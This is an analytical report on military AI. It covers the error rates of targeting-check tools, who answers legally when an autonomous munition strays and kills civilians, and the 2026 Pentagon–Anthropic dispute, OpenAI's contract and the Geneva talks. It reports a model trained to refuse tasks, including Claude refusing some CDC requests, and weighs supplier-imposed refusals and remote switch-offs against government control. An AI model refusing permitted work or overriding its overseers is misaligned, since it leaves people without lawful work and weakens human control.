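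Palantir has already built something similar. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that since the strike, Maven has gained tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. The tools have reportedly caught some anomalies, though no outsider seems to have tested them.

In the invented headquarters, this could cut wrong strikes from nearly three a day to about one. Four of its 200 daily proposals are wrong. Suppose the new check flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers then get about 13 flagged targets a day, and can spend an hour on each and still have almost nine minutes for every other target. If they catch nine in ten of the errors among the flagged targets and three in ten among the rest, about one wrong strike a day remains. Even if automation bias made them stop checking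 unflagged targets, the number would stay close to one.

So the case for better tools is strong as long as the number of targets stays the same. But a headquarters that trusts its software more may ask it for more targets. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 recommends AI for checking data and also predicts that it will "increase the tempo of operations". At 600 proposals a day, the check would flag about 39 targets, and spending an hour on each would take up nearly all of the four shifts, leaving reviewers about six seconds for each of the others. More than three wrong strikes a day would get through, slightly more than before the headquarters had the check, and the rule of five civilian deaths per strike would now permit 3,000 deaths a day.

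## Who answers when a machine goes beyond its orders

A reviewer who approves a target after six seconds is still on record as having approved the strike. When a loitering munition attacks something outside its assigned area, nobody has approved the target, and the rules of engagement forbade the attack. But people still built, tested and launched the weapon, and a government chose to use it in war.

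Suppose the battery working under the invented rules card launches a munition at six in the morning. The enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, and by nine the munition calculates that it is inside the 20-kilometre box when it is actually 3 kilometres east of it. Its software wrongly classifies a flour lorry as a missile launcher, and the munition attacks, killing the driver and his son. Testers had found that the munition strays from its box on one patrol in 10,000, but they had never tested it against false signals, which raise the rate to one in 20.

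### Four ways to answer for one lorry

The driver's family may want to see somebody in prison, but a criminal court would have to find a person with a guilty mind. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that courts could convict someone who develops or uses an autonomous weapon intending to attack civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Nobody in the battery had that intent or knowledge. Lawyers disagree about whether *recklessness*, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. Failing to take precautions breaches the law of armed conflict but is not in itself an international crime.

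Military discipline does not always require intent. An American service member can face a court martial for neglecting a duty he should have known about, and a superior can reprimand him or remove him from his post without a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for another building, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime, because its investigators found that the attack was unintentional.

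A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for any breach of its obligations by its agents and must make amends, usually with money. Ministers are also politically accountable to the legislature for policy and competence, whether or not anyone broke the law, and the worst penalty they face is normally the loss of office.

Criminal, disciplinary, state and political responsibility for the same attack can have different outcomes. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an airstrike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. It killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there, and the army took no disciplinary action. Germany paid the families but did not accept legal liability, and its courts later rejected their claims for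 compensation. The man who had been defence minister at the time of the strike resigned from the cabinet within three months over how his ministry had handled information about the deaths.

### From the operator to the state

| Who | What would make them answerable | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Entering the wrong box through carelessness, or moving it on purpose | Disciplinary hearing or court martial; a war crimes trial if it was on purpose |
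| Battery commander | Launching despite a warning of false signals, or after earlier munitions had strayed | Disciplinary hearing or court martial; a war crimes trial only with proof of intent or knowledge, or perhaps recklessness |
| Officer who approved the ROE | Approving rules that permit unlawful attacks, or relying on an area limit he knew the weapon could not keep | Mostly military discipline |
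| Weapons reviewers | Approving the weapon without evidence of how it copes with jamming | Discipline or dismissal; a criminal court if they falsified results |
| Developers | Hiding a known fault, or knowingly helping someone commit a war crime | Civil courts for the fault; criminal courts for fraud or complicity |
| Minister | Fielding the weapon against advice, or cutting the tests | The legislature |
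| State | A breach of its obligations by any of its agents | Negotiation, or an international court if both states accept its authority |

In the case described, the operator entered the right coordinates. The commander had a test report that put the risk at one in 10,000, and nobody had warned him about the false signals. The officer who approved the ROE wrote a sound limit. The reviewers are most at fault, because they never asked for a test with false signals, which any satellite-guided munition may meet. They are also the least likely to be tried.

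Developers also have considerable legal protection. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), an American contractor has a defence against claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of that the government did not. Relatives of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

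In the lorry case, too, the family's best hope is probably a payment from the state. The attack was clearly the state's act, since its soldiers launched the munition. Showing that it was unlawful is harder because, as Bo and her co-authors point out, an unintended harmful incident may not break the law. The family's government would therefore have to argue that the state took too few precautions, citing the missing test. Its case would be easier if the lorry had been across a border in a neutral country, where the battery had no right to attack anything.

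### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Military lawyers have an established doctrine for holding senior people liable for what their forces do. After the Second World War an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita over massacres by Japanese troops in the Philippines, without proof that he had ordered them, and in 1946 the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. In its modern form, *command responsibility* requires a prosecutor to prove roughly the following:

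1. The accused had effective command and control of the forces.
2. Someone in those forces committed a crime.
3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or were about to.
4. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it for investigation.

The Rome Statute also requires the crime to result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. It is more lenient towards civilian superiors such as ministers, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

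The case against the battery commander fails at the second step. A munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime, and without a subordinate's crime the commander is not liable under this doctrine. The duty to punish makes no sense for a munition either. The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. If the operator had moved the box to cover a market, and the commander had found out and let him carry on, the commander would be liable for the operator's crime.

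Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes another use for the doctrine. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) suggests defining meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. He does not ask commanders to control every shot a machine fires, because they do not control every shot their soldiers fire. In his view, they must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

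His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander might confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. She could keep her helicopters for the towns, where human pilots are better at telling soldiers from civilians. Nearer the towns she would need further controls, such as no-fire areas or a human supervisor.

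In the lorry case, the commander had set an area limit, but the munition applied it using a position the enemy had falsified, so he did not have the control that Miller's proposal requires. He also did not understand the weapon's limits, because nobody had tested them. Miller would blame this on the superiors who gave the commander a misleading account of the weapon's reliability, unless the commander should have known better.

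Miller also claims that commanders could be criminally liable if they failed to take the measures needed to prevent a machine's misuse of force. This is doubtful under the doctrine of command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate. His proposal works better as a standard for designing weapons and running units than as a basis for convicting commanders. A commander who kept launching munitions that he knew were hitting civilian lorries might himself be guilty of a war crime, and the prosecutor would not need to rely on command responsibility.

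Miller also answers the worry that a machine may do something nobody could have foreseen. He says this can happen only once, because the commander must investigate the first incident and can hardly call a second one unforeseeable. He compares the first incident to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. His argument holds for one commander and one fault. But at one stray in 20 patrols, a battery has about an even chance of its first stray within 14 patrols, and if 50 batteries used the munition without sharing reports, each could have its own unforeseen first incident. A different fault, such as one that occurs in snow, would also be unforeseen the first time. Miller's argument therefore depends on every unit learning quickly of any other unit's accident.

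### The people who test and approve the weapon

Cherry and Johnson, American lieutenant colonels who taught law at the Naval War College, argue in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that weapons reviews, rules of engagement and the ordinary targeting process already give commanders enough control. The targeting process starts with the commander's objectives, followed by choosing targets, comparing weapons, making a decision, carrying out the attack and assessing it afterwards. At the decision stage, the commander approves the planned attack, rejects it or approves it with changes.

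Cherry and Johnson maintain that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one could achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces. An investigator can therefore ask the battery commander why he did not send a drone with a human pilot, and he should be able to answer. As a defence of the system, however, their argument covers only what people decide before launch. The ROE set the right limit, but the munition still destroyed the lorry because it could not determine where it was. Cherry and Johnson accept that whether a machine may find, identify and attack a target by itself depends on whether people have designed, tested and certified it to do so, so the question of who answers leads back to the reviewers.

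In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the law professor Geoffrey Corn (2016) argues for moving criminal liability in the same direction. He starts from the idea that a soldier is already an autonomous weapon. Armies trust soldiers to use their judgement because commanders train and supervise them, and commanders have a strong reason to do this well because they can be held liable for soldiers' crimes that they should have foreseen. A commander in the field has almost no influence on a machine's decisions, but the official who decides that the weapon is fit to buy and issue does.

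Corn calls his alternative *procurement responsibility*. If a weapon breaks the law of armed conflict, and the process that approved it was objectively inadequate to ensure compliance, the official who approved it would bear responsibility for the violation, but the engineers and legal advisers who assisted would not. Fear of prosecution should make officials cautious. Corn thinks they can reasonably demand more certainty about a machine than about a recruit, because experts can examine and debug software. By contrast, no examination revealed what was wrong with Robert Bales, the American sergeant who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012.

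Corn admits that the present doctrine of command responsibility would not cover procurement officials, because they seldom command anyone. States would have to create a new offence and decide how it applies to conditional approvals. If an official approved the munition "except where the enemy is known to falsify satellite signals", part of the responsibility would return to the commander. That would be an improvement, because the commander would at least have been warned. The official should not bear all the responsibility, because the commander still chooses where and when to use the weapon, and even a sound weapon can do terrible harm over a crowded city.

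In the United States the offence would have obvious defendants, because Directive 3000.09 requires named senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before troops receive them. The offence would be harder to apply if the official had retired years before the accident or had approved a version of the software that engineers later replaced.

### The responsibility gap

All these proposals assume that somebody can fairly take the blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow denies it for machines that really choose their own targets. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. He asks whom to put on trial. His argument runs:

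1. It is just to fight a war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the machine's choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because his orders did not determine them.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

So it is unethical to send such a machine to war.

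Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.

The usual reply is that whoever knowingly accepts a risk is responsible for it. Sparrow agrees in the case of artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. He also agrees for existing autonomous weapons, as long as their autonomy only means that they are hard to predict. The munition that hit the flour lorry belongs in that group, because it attacked as a result of two wrong calculations and not for reasons of its own.

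The reply needs one refinement, because people can accept only the risks they know about or ought to know about. The battery commander accepted a risk of one stray in 10,000 patrols, and it would be unfair to treat him as if he had accepted one in 20. Responsibility for the added risk lies with whoever approved the weapon without the test, or with an intelligence officer who knew about the false signals and failed to pass on a warning. If everyone had tested and warned properly and the lorry was the one case in 10,000, it would be an accident for which the state should pay compensation and nobody should go to prison. Sparrow allows for accidents in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

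This reply works less well for machines that keep learning after they are tested, because nobody can say how large a risk the commander is accepting. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear the blame, and whose commanders do not fully control them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges did not have to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did, because putting them into battle was itself a crime. By the same reasoning, states could make it an offence to field a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough. Sparrow might well approve, since he thinks such weapons should not be used in war.

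Some philosophers suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This resembles the way a minister answers to parliament for a department, and it would give the families of those killed a named person to hold responsible. It could not support a criminal conviction, because courts punish people for what they did and knew, regardless of what they promised.

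*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues against the idea of a responsibility gap, on the ground that a machine that makes genuine decisions must also bear responsibility for them. Child soldiers are some evidence that one can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But a munition that matches shapes to a library of pictures is much further from making a decision than any child is, so the objection to the gap is sound for the weapons that armies are likely to have soon.

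### The principle of 2019

Governments have taken a position on part of this question. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The United Nations' *Final report* (2019) on the treaty members' meeting that November lists them in an annex. Principle (b) holds that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for "developing, deploying and using" new weapons in accordance with international law, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

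A superior can discipline every person in such a chain of command, so the principle rules out the excuse that the machine did it. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) saw some value in affirming this. But the principle creates no offence or court, so a state that follows it must still rely on existing law.

The word "developing" is a problem because engineers at a private company do not belong to any military chain of command. Their only link to one is the official who accepts their weapon on the state's behalf, which is another reason to take Corn's proposal seriously. By contrast, under a set of principles published by E-International Relations, responsibility rests above all with the operators who use the weapons and passes through the chain of command. In the lorry case, that would mean starting with the soldier who typed the right numbers.

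Despite the experts' agreement, delegations disagreed about whether autonomy could lead to an accountability gap at all, according to the chair's summary published by the United Nations (2019). The United States argued in a working paper for the United Nations (2019) that a responsible command carries out its legal duties as a whole, and that not every individual has to carry out every duty. For example, the officer who decides whether a precaution is feasible may be the one with the authority to provide the resources for it.

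Armies divide duties among many people, so a duty can easily belong to nobody. If the intelligence staff and the battery each assumed that the other was monitoring satellite signals, the lorry's driver died even though each did its own job. Bo and colleagues say it is unclear what a responsible chain looks like for autonomous weapons, and recommend that states work out who should do what, when and where. They also observe that the experts have spent far more time on what people must do beforehand than on how to trace a violation back to a person afterwards.

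### What an inquiry would need

Tracing it back depends on records. For the lorry, investigators would want at least these:

- the ROE in force at nine o'clock, with the time at which the battery received them;
- the munition's settings, including the corners of the box, the minimum confidence, and who entered or changed them;
- the exact version of its software;
- its sensor data, meaning the camera images, the satellite signals it received and its own record of speed and heading;
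- the approvals, from the launch order back to the weapons review, with the test reports and any waivers;
- warnings about jamming, with the names of the people who received them.

Most of this information exists before launch, so the army can store it on the ground. It should keep a copy outside the battery, because the battery has an interest in the result. The sensor data are harder to preserve, because the munition destroys itself and jamming may stop it from transmitting. Designers could have it send a short message before each attack with its position, the target class and the confidence, which would take far less bandwidth than video. They could also fit a memory unit that survives the explosion, like an airliner's flight recorder, though an enemy might find it first.

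With these records, engineers can rerun the attack and change one input at a time. If the software holds fire when they replace the false position with the true one, the false signals were necessary for the deaths. The software also holds fire when they keep the false position but correct the label on the lorry, so the misidentification was necessary too. The commander had accepted some risk of misidentification when he launched, but nobody had told him about the risk from false signals. The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence against him, and the first is stronger evidence against the reviewers.

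An experiment of this kind shows which input mattered, but it may not explain why the software mistook a lorry for a launcher. Bo and her co-authors expect digital logs and audits to help investigators, and opaque software to hinder them. Miller would require "understandable AI", meaning software whose reasons a person can review. He thinks that commanders who could not explain an accident without it would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

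Software that only proposes targets also needs records. The Cove suggests that after every strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit should record the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would then collect the records from many units, as Miller's argument about second accidents requires. The same article raises the question of whether lawyers should review such software again whenever its supplier updates or replaces the model.

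A legislature needs much of the same evidence, and it usually depends on the ministry it is questioning to provide it. Congress has had this problem with the unpublished report on the Minab school. A law could require the ministry to give the records to an independent inspector within a fixed number of days of any strike outside the rules, with secret material going to a committee cleared to read it. The time limit should run from the strike, not from the end of the investigation as in the House bill on Minab. The law should also require the army to keep a copy of the software used in the attack. Without one, investigators can't test the weapon as it was when it hit the lorry if engineers have since updated every munition.

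## Who may set the limits: governments, treaties or suppliers

The software that investigators would want to rerun often belongs to a private company, which may have its own views on how an army should use it. In 2026 the American government fell out with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, because the company refused to let the military use its language model, Claude, for two purposes. The government answered that no supplier may limit how elected leaders and their commanders use lawful force. No statute or treaty settled the matter.

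### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly do not dispute. It shows that the Pentagon at first accepted those terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

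That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exception for autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company defended the exception for surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". A better model might remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

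Amodei accepted in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

Hegseth had met the company two days earlier. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that Hegseth was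 threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses of AI that Anthropic refused to support: mass surveillance of Americans and the development of autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reports. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could enforce those limits.

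President Trump posted his answer at 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, nine minutes after Central Command received his order to attack Iran. He wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power". The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

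The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto rests mainly on one meeting. Michael said in a court declaration that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions, and an exception would have loosened the limit. This is still the government's best point, because a company that a commander has to call during an operation becomes part of his chain of command. Under a flat ban, he would know in advance what he can't use the software for.

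### OpenAI's contract

As the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 8 July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper, the Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI both limits it had refused from Anthropic, and a third.

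In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but the strength of OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons does depend on its wording. If the ban covers every use of its technology to direct such weapons, it is much the same as Anthropic's. If it applies only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, it adds very little and will weaken whenever the Pentagon loosens its policy.

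OpenAI says the role of companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. This role is more modest than a veto but still gives companies some part in the decisions.

### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought the company could have "readily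 dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing one company's financial loss against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict".

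On 25 September the same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The statute covers the risk that someone might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A supplier's motive is irrelevant on that reading. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

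On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not seem to have answered by the end of that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

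Judge Lin ruled on how the government may treat a critic, and the appeals court ruled on the meaning of "risk" in one statute. Neither court decided whether a supplier should be able to keep its product out of autonomous weapons.

### Four kinds of limit

The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual, while the appeals court stressed that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". The difference matters a good deal to a commander. Suppose the loitering munition from the invented battery uses a private company's software to recognise launchers, and the company objects to autonomous attacks.

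| Limit | What happens when the munition finds a launcher | What the government can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses to sell | The munition carries another firm's software | Buy elsewhere, or build its own |
| A clause in the contract forbids the use | The munition attacks, and the government is in breach | Renegotiate, or defend itself in court |
| The company has trained the software to refuse | The munition does not attack | Find the refusal in testing and reject the software |
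| The company can switch the software off remotely | The munition attacks, unless the company has switched it off | Nothing in time |

Anthropic's two limits were contract clauses. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once deployed. The version it made for national security users had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores.

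The appeals court's point still has some merit, because training affects which tasks a model will carry out. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Discovering such a refusal in combat could be dangerous. But a deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Tests can miss rare refusals, as they can miss rare errors, which is a reason to test thoroughly and to require suppliers to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse.

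A supplier's power to switch a service on or off remotely is the worst kind of limit for political control. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it to guide sea drones against Russian warships. He said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. He may have judged the risk of escalation correctly, but a government should have made that decision.

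### May a company refuse?

The government's case starts from the principle that force needs public authority. Amodei holds no elected office, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse him money. If one supplier can attach conditions to how the military fights, so can the firms that make its engines, maps and radios. A commander with thirty suppliers might then have thirty extra sets of rules of engagement, none written by anyone in his chain of command. Some would be worse than Anthropic's. For example, a company with factories in China might forbid the military to use its software to defend Taiwan.

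Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon on narrower ground. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that a company creates uncertainty if it supplies something the military depends on but reserves control over lawful uses.

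This is a convincing argument against remote switches and real-time permissions, but it does not show that a company must sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the government free to fight as it chose.

Anthropic's case is partly about safety and partly about law. A manufacturer may warn that its missile fails in extreme cold, and decline to sell it for use in the Arctic, without taking command of the army. Amodei gave a similar warning about using Claude in autonomous weapons. He probably knows more than Pentagon officials do about how his models fail, even if they know far more about war.

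The argument about law is harder for the government to answer. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. Besides the law of armed conflict, the main limit on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Secretary can rewrite. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore leaves much to the Pentagon's own rules. Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon did not want such weapons did not bind Hegseth or later officials.

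But a company's voluntary limits are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and it could drop the others under new owners or after a bad year. The public has no vote on that either. A refusal to sell can also weaken political control. If every firm able to build such models adopted the same limit, the government could not buy elsewhere, and their refusals together would amount to a veto. OpenAI's contract terms suggest that this could happen. The government would then have to build its own model or ask Congress for the power to compel a company to supply one.

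### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June Trump made much of the government's position official policy. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, describes "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for how their organisations use AI.

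The memorandum gives suppliers no place in this chain. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year. The memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, so that losing one matters less.

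The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company may not withdraw a deployed model on its own initiative, even if it has safety concerns. This follows from the principle of political authority, but it makes warnings more important. Suppose the supplier of the munition's software discovers in January that the software mistakes snow-covered lorries for launchers. The supplier should tell the ministry at once and let the ministry decide. It should not switch off every munition in the middle of a war, because the army may be relying on them to stop missiles. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, which might help.

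It is less clear how the memorandum's bar on preventing the military's use of a system applies to software that a company has trained to refuse certain tasks. Such training could count as prevention, but the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and suppliers achieve that partly by training models not to do certain things. The sensible reading would allow a refusal that the supplier disclosed and the government accepted before buying.

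The memorandum gives the President more control over agencies than it gives Congress or the courts over him. Agencies must report their exceptions within 30 days to two presidential advisers, not to Congress. A classified annex deals with sensitive questions, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service".

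*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, is more favourable to the memorandum. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible. He adds that this works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and reports growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. He would give that power to Congress.

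### What Congress has done

The Constitution supports Nguyen. It makes the President commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to raise armies and to make rules for the "Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". A statute on autonomous weapons would therefore be an exercise of political authority, unlike a clause in Anthropic's contract.

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision bans anything. If the Pentagon updated the directive by September without publishing it, the committees should know.

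In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write limits close to Anthropic's into law. It would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and restrict the use of AI to monitor Americans. Congress does not seem to have passed it. If it did, somebody would still have to decide whether a commander authorises each death by launching a six-hour patrol or must approve each target.

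Nguyen suggests instead putting the revised directive into defence legislation once the Pentagon issues it. Congress might, however, adopt the directive only by name, which would leave the Pentagon free to rewrite it. The same problem arose in 2005, when Congress limited military interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, which the Pentagon could still change. Ten years later Congress required the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. A similar rule for Directive 3000.09 would let the Pentagon update the directive as the technology changes, but require it to publish each revision first.

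Some legislatures have more direct control over operations. The German government needs parliament's approval for armed deployments abroad. It proposes a mandate that fixes the task, the area, the maximum number of troops and the end date, and parliament can accept or reject the mandate but not amend it. To continue past the end date, the government must ask again. A mandate could easily cover autonomous weapons by specifying which ones the troops may take and what those weapons may be used to attack.

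### Geneva, November 2026

A statute binds a government only until the legislature repeals it, and it does not limit other countries' weapons. Treaties can bind governments more durably and limit other countries' weapons too. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, where many hoped to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

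NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

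The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block the rest. Even if each party independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In Geneva, Russian objections over procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates spent hours on a handful of words. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that some countries have the power and others the majority.

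The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, with the parties giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the text uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts might therefore produce either a binding protocol or non-binding recommendations in 2028.

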